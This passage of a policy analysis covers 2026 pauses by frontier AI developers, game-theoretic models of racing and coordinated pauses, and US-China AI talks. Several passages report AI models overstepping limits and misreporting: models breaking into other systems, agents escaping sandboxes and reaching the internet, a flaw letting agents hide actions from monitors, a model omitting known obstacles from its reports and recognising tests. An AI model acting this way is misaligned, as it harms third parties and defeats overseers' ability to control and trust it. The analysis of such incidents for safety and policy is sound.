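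OpenAI had one advantage over Anthropic because it dealt with the government's concerns before launch. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before the Fable order. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the request but made clear that it didn't want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default".

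OpenAI released Sol to the general public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that OpenAI didn't need permission.

These delays show that a government can slow two close competitors at about the same time, but they don't show how a developer behaves when it is free to choose. Fable 5 was back eight days before Sol's general release, so OpenAI couldn't use Fable 5's absence to sell Sol to everyone.

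### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI made its own decisions to hold back training or models several times between July and September 2026:

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure during internal use | Not stated; disclosed on July 20 |
| Training of its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
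| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Possible "Critical" cyber abilities | Several weeks; launched on September 3 |
| Its largest planned training run | Need for stronger security and evidence of alignment | Until August 28 |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures to stay within its authorisation and report accurately | Never released |

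OpenAI's decision to slow development of its Astra model is the clearest case of a developer keeping a written promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, and slowed the model's development because its framework required it to. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge less than six months earlier, but that didn't visibly weaken OpenAI's commitment in this case.

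The slowdown was partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs to see how its models behaved, and it restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place.

By the time Astra launched, OpenAI had evidence that it was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, with its production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI credits alignment work that had long been under way, so not all of this improvement came from the delay. Astra also tends to recognise when it is being tested, so these results may overstate its safety.

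OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI said the agents found no easy way to get online while evading its monitors (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

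OpenAI announced this only on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research said their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own claim that it was safe to resume.

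### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI was shelving the model, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its replacement seven weeks later, on November 17.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not good enough at telling users what it had done, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't clearly fix the problem. In the system card, quoted by Zvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra.

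OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to jailbreak. It changed which high-risk requests the model refuses and went ahead with the release. Zvi says the change solved only part of the problem. The model was the first OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

OpenAI seems to have kept its place at the front despite its two short pauses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. Developers choose which results to advertise, so this is weak evidence of an overall lead, but it suggests that the pauses didn't badly damage the company.

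### What competitors did meanwhile

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Its position had shifted by August 31, when it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then it had also admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

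Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

No other developer paused in response to OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. During that time, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters and 9to5Google. OpenAI did try to make some of its own precautions mandatory for other developers. Its *Pacing our model development* called for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing. A company that already does such monitoring is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to do it too.

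OpenAI also had to consider its own staff. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. The race models don't include this effect. A short pause may save time if rushing would drive away the people a developer needs to build its next system.

### Two explanations of the pauses

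One explanation is that a developer that finds a serious problem will stop to deal with it even if its competitors keep going. A more sceptical explanation is that developers stop only if there has been a public incident and their rivals are slowed too.

The sceptical explanation best fits the events of July. OpenAI had several earlier warnings but paused training only after Hugging Face made the break-in public. Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents it had disclosed.

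Later decisions fit this pattern less well. Internal tests led OpenAI to slow Astra and to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also restricted staff access to its model for long tasks after failures in internal use, and told the public afterwards, though this was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

The trigger for the September pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's count of 11 days implies that the pause began about September 20, before the company had told the public about the research model that reached the internet. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, places the pause at the end of the month, shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time, which may have made it more cautious about problems that only it knew of.

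There is less evidence that developers wait for their rivals to slow down before doing so themselves. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic was insisting that it didn't need one, even if Anthropic had quietly stopped some work. In September, OpenAI paused while two of its main competitors were releasing new models.

None of this refutes the race models, because the pauses were short. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it removes at least 0.0825 of cumulative hazard. For a two-week pause, the requirement is

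$$0.0825 \times \frac{14}{30.4} \approx 0.038$$

In the 75 percent scenario, that would lower the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. A purely self-interested lab whose agents had just broken into another company could easily believe that two weeks of repairs would reduce the risk by that much. Gan's common rule would make the labs take about four years longer than when racing, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that a developer would voluntarily accept such a delay.

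The two explanations predict different things for the next release. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is easier to jailbreak than the last one, there has been no public incident for months, and a competitor has just launched something better. If developers stay cautious even under competition, this one will delay the model until it has fixed the problem. If the sceptics are right, it will add what safeguards it can and release the model on schedule.

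GPT-6.2 Astra came close to being such a test. OpenAI released it with known weaknesses, including some that make the model harder to monitor, but tightened the default limits on cyber work even though this made the model less useful to paying customers. The evidence so far suggests that a developer will accept a delay of a few weeks for a problem it knows how to fix. A problem that took a year to fix would be a much harder test, and no developer has yet faced one in public.

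## Common rules and agreements

A developer that needs a year to fix a safety problem loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too. A common rule could make them wait, provided somebody can check that everyone obeys it. Some rules are much easier to check than others, but the easiest to check do the least to slow a race between developers.

### Minimum safeguards

An inspector can check a minimum standard for safeguards with little more than access to the finished model. FAR.AI published such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, along with its leaderboard. It lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand, and defences against all of them are already in use among developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for any model they buy, use it to decide which models to test most closely, and refer to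 it in international talks.

A shared minimum standard would make it harder for users to get around one model's safeguards by switching to a model with weaker ones. But it would do little for open-weight models. FAR.AI also warns that a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure. The standard is based on what the better developers already do, so if all their safeguards fall behind the danger, their models will still pass.

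American state laws mostly require disclosure. The Decoder describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Officials can easily see whether a company has published its plan, but it is harder to see whether the company follows it. Because the company writes the plan, it can also loosen the plan's requirements.

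Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Dario Amodei wants an American agency to have similar powers. According to The Decoder, he called in June 2026 for compulsory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The agency would be able to block a model that failed.

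On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks mainly its reputation.

None of these measures limits how fast a developer may advance. The EU can keep a dangerous AI model off its market, but the developer can still train the next one. In Gan's model of racing labs, a higher minimum for safety research led the labs to move faster.

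### Limits on speed

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which they want working before anyone has to decide whether to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause.

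The AI Futures Project has proposed four kinds of brake. Gan sets out what an inspector would have to see to enforce each one, and each has an obvious weakness:

| Rule | Example | What an inspector must see | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves models | A developer can disguise training as other work |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the developer classifies its work, and what it publishes | Some work serves both safety and capability |
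| Older models for research | AI research uses models from nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use | Staff can consult a newer model informally |
| Risk cap | 1% chance of catastrophe a month per company | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Nobody can measure it |

The minimum shares would leave at most 5 percent of computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario. A developer could get round this limit by relabelling capability work as safety research.

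An outsider working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes embedded evaluators of this kind as the first of three steps, followed by coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Axios reported that Trump rejected the idea of guardrails within days, saying that AI needed only a strong, smart president.

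The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI suggest that such evaluators would be useful. But evaluators only provide information, so somebody still has to decide when a company must slow down. In the United States, an agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise between AI companies to hold back better models can look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies' fear of an investigation may discourage even joint testing and information sharing.

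Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce they will judge good-faith safety research under this more lenient rule. The announcement would help with joint research, but might not cover a promise to release products later.

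*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, or appoint a single auditor and all pause if it finds dangerous capabilities. The fourth option is a law requiring the tests and pauses. A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because developers wouldn't have to make deals with each other.

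### A cap on risk

A fixed limit on research slows every developer down, however safe its models are. A cap on risk lets a developer move faster once it has found better protection, which gives it a reason to do safety research. In exchange, the regulator gives up control over how long development is delayed. Gan explains that a limit on computing power fixes the dates but lets the risk vary.

Nobody can measure whether a company meets the AI Futures Project's risk limit of 1 percent a month. Three assessors might put a company's risk at 0.3, 1 and 4 percent. The company would pass if the regulator used the middle estimate and fail if it used the highest, and nobody could show which assessor was right.

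A clean record is weak evidence that a company meets a numerical cap on risk, since even a company with a 5 percent monthly risk of catastrophe has a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without one. Assessors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as escapes from sandboxes and missed alerts, and there is no accepted way to turn that evidence into a probability. Until there is, whether a company meets the cap will depend on whose judgement is used.

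### How long a pause between rivals could last

A national rule also leaves foreign developers free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. That gap is an assumption, but it is close to the lag AISI measured for open-weight models in cybersecurity.

The follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower closes the gap $G$ at a rate of $a + \delta G$ per month, where $a$ is its own research and $\delta G$ is what it picks up from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less left to pick up. If its own research speed stays constant, the follower draws level after

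$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months, where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. If the leader's discoveries initially contribute 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, $T$ is twice the original lead. A leader that is six months ahead can therefore halt for 12 months before the follower catches up.

In the scenario, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe in either country falls from 80 to 29 percent. Other national rules can backfire. A monthly risk cap on the leader lowers its own risk from 75 to 65 percent, but the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

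If both countries pause, the pause can last longer. The global risk falls to 7 percent after a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent after 36 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If the other country instead continues until it finishes development too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

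Each country also has a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret scores 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, and the other scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both score 1.0. When $p$ is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

$$1.0p + 3.2(1-p) \le 2.5$$

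so $p$ has to be at least 32 percent.

For a follower that cheats, "in time" means before it catches up. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must search to reach that 32 percent. With $w$ months available, the search lowers each country's score by about $10.3/w$. Pausing together scores 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country will accept a larger reduction than that, and the agreement fails once $w$ falls below 6.9 months.

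The time available shrinks even if both countries obey, because they keep adding chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

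The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, a 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement even at the start.

If a government needs two months to restart its own research after a warning, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. But if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to each of them, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

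This is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited centres. In Gan's model, a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, stronger terms or a limit on new chips.

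### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the scores and monitoring costs for illustration, and the dates are sensitive to them. When Gan uses the risks from the 75 percent scenario instead, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the countries gain less by cooperating and the agreement lasts only a few days.

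How long cooperation lasts also depends on the follower's strength. In the main example, the follower's own research is as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. That seems low for a country with several developers close to the frontier. If the follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader instead of 81 percent, cooperation ends at month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

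But the model may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because it counts overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If finishing first is what counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

A country could still cheat under monitoring that would deter a rational government. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, a country that cheats escapes detection about two times in three. More inspections would raise the chance of detection, but they could also expose military secrets, a risk that Gan leaves out.

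### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said it would be in November.

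The US and China plan to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and assign technical staff to the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training programme, because each side would choose what to report.

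Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump's November trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and share good practice in testing models. Trump and Xi Jinping met there on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

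Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously insisted that regulation would help China win. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

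None of this resembles the agreement in Gan's model, which requires declared computing power, inspections and a limit on research. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze.

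Meanwhile, the United States is trying to gain time by widening its lead over China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Better protection of research secrets may therefore gain more time than chip controls. Both could make any agreement last longer, but chip controls may also make China less willing to negotiate.

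### Objections to slowing down

Bessent's main objection to a pause is that the United States would give up its best defence. He said that American labs must keep their lead to protect the country against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a pause of a few months by a country with a year to spare. It is weaker still against a verified pause by both countries, which would preserve the gap in capability. However, the year to spare is an estimate from a model that assumes a rate of copying, and a government that stakes its security on that estimate will want better evidence.

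Another objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI, including medicines that could save lives. Those who favour pacing can reply that customers may get more from existing models in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers, while Gan's full-speed lab gives them 45 percent.

If the computing power goes to safety research instead, customers bear more of the loss. Under Gan's plan that begins with a year of safety research, customers get nothing for two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1 percent under the plan of this kind with the smallest loss, which takes 7.5 months longer than full speed. A patient waiting for a treatment might not accept either delay, and neither percentage includes the value of lives.

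Trump objects to the rules themselves. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Rules do have drawbacks, and officials may write them badly or leave them in place too long. But developing ways to verify a pause doesn't commit anyone to pausing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the employees' request partly for this reason, and reads it as preparation rather than a call to change the pace now.

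Some people think preparation alone is not enough. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. Amodei also worries about timing, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A government that starts designing inspections only after deciding on a pause could spend much of the available time working out how to count the chips.
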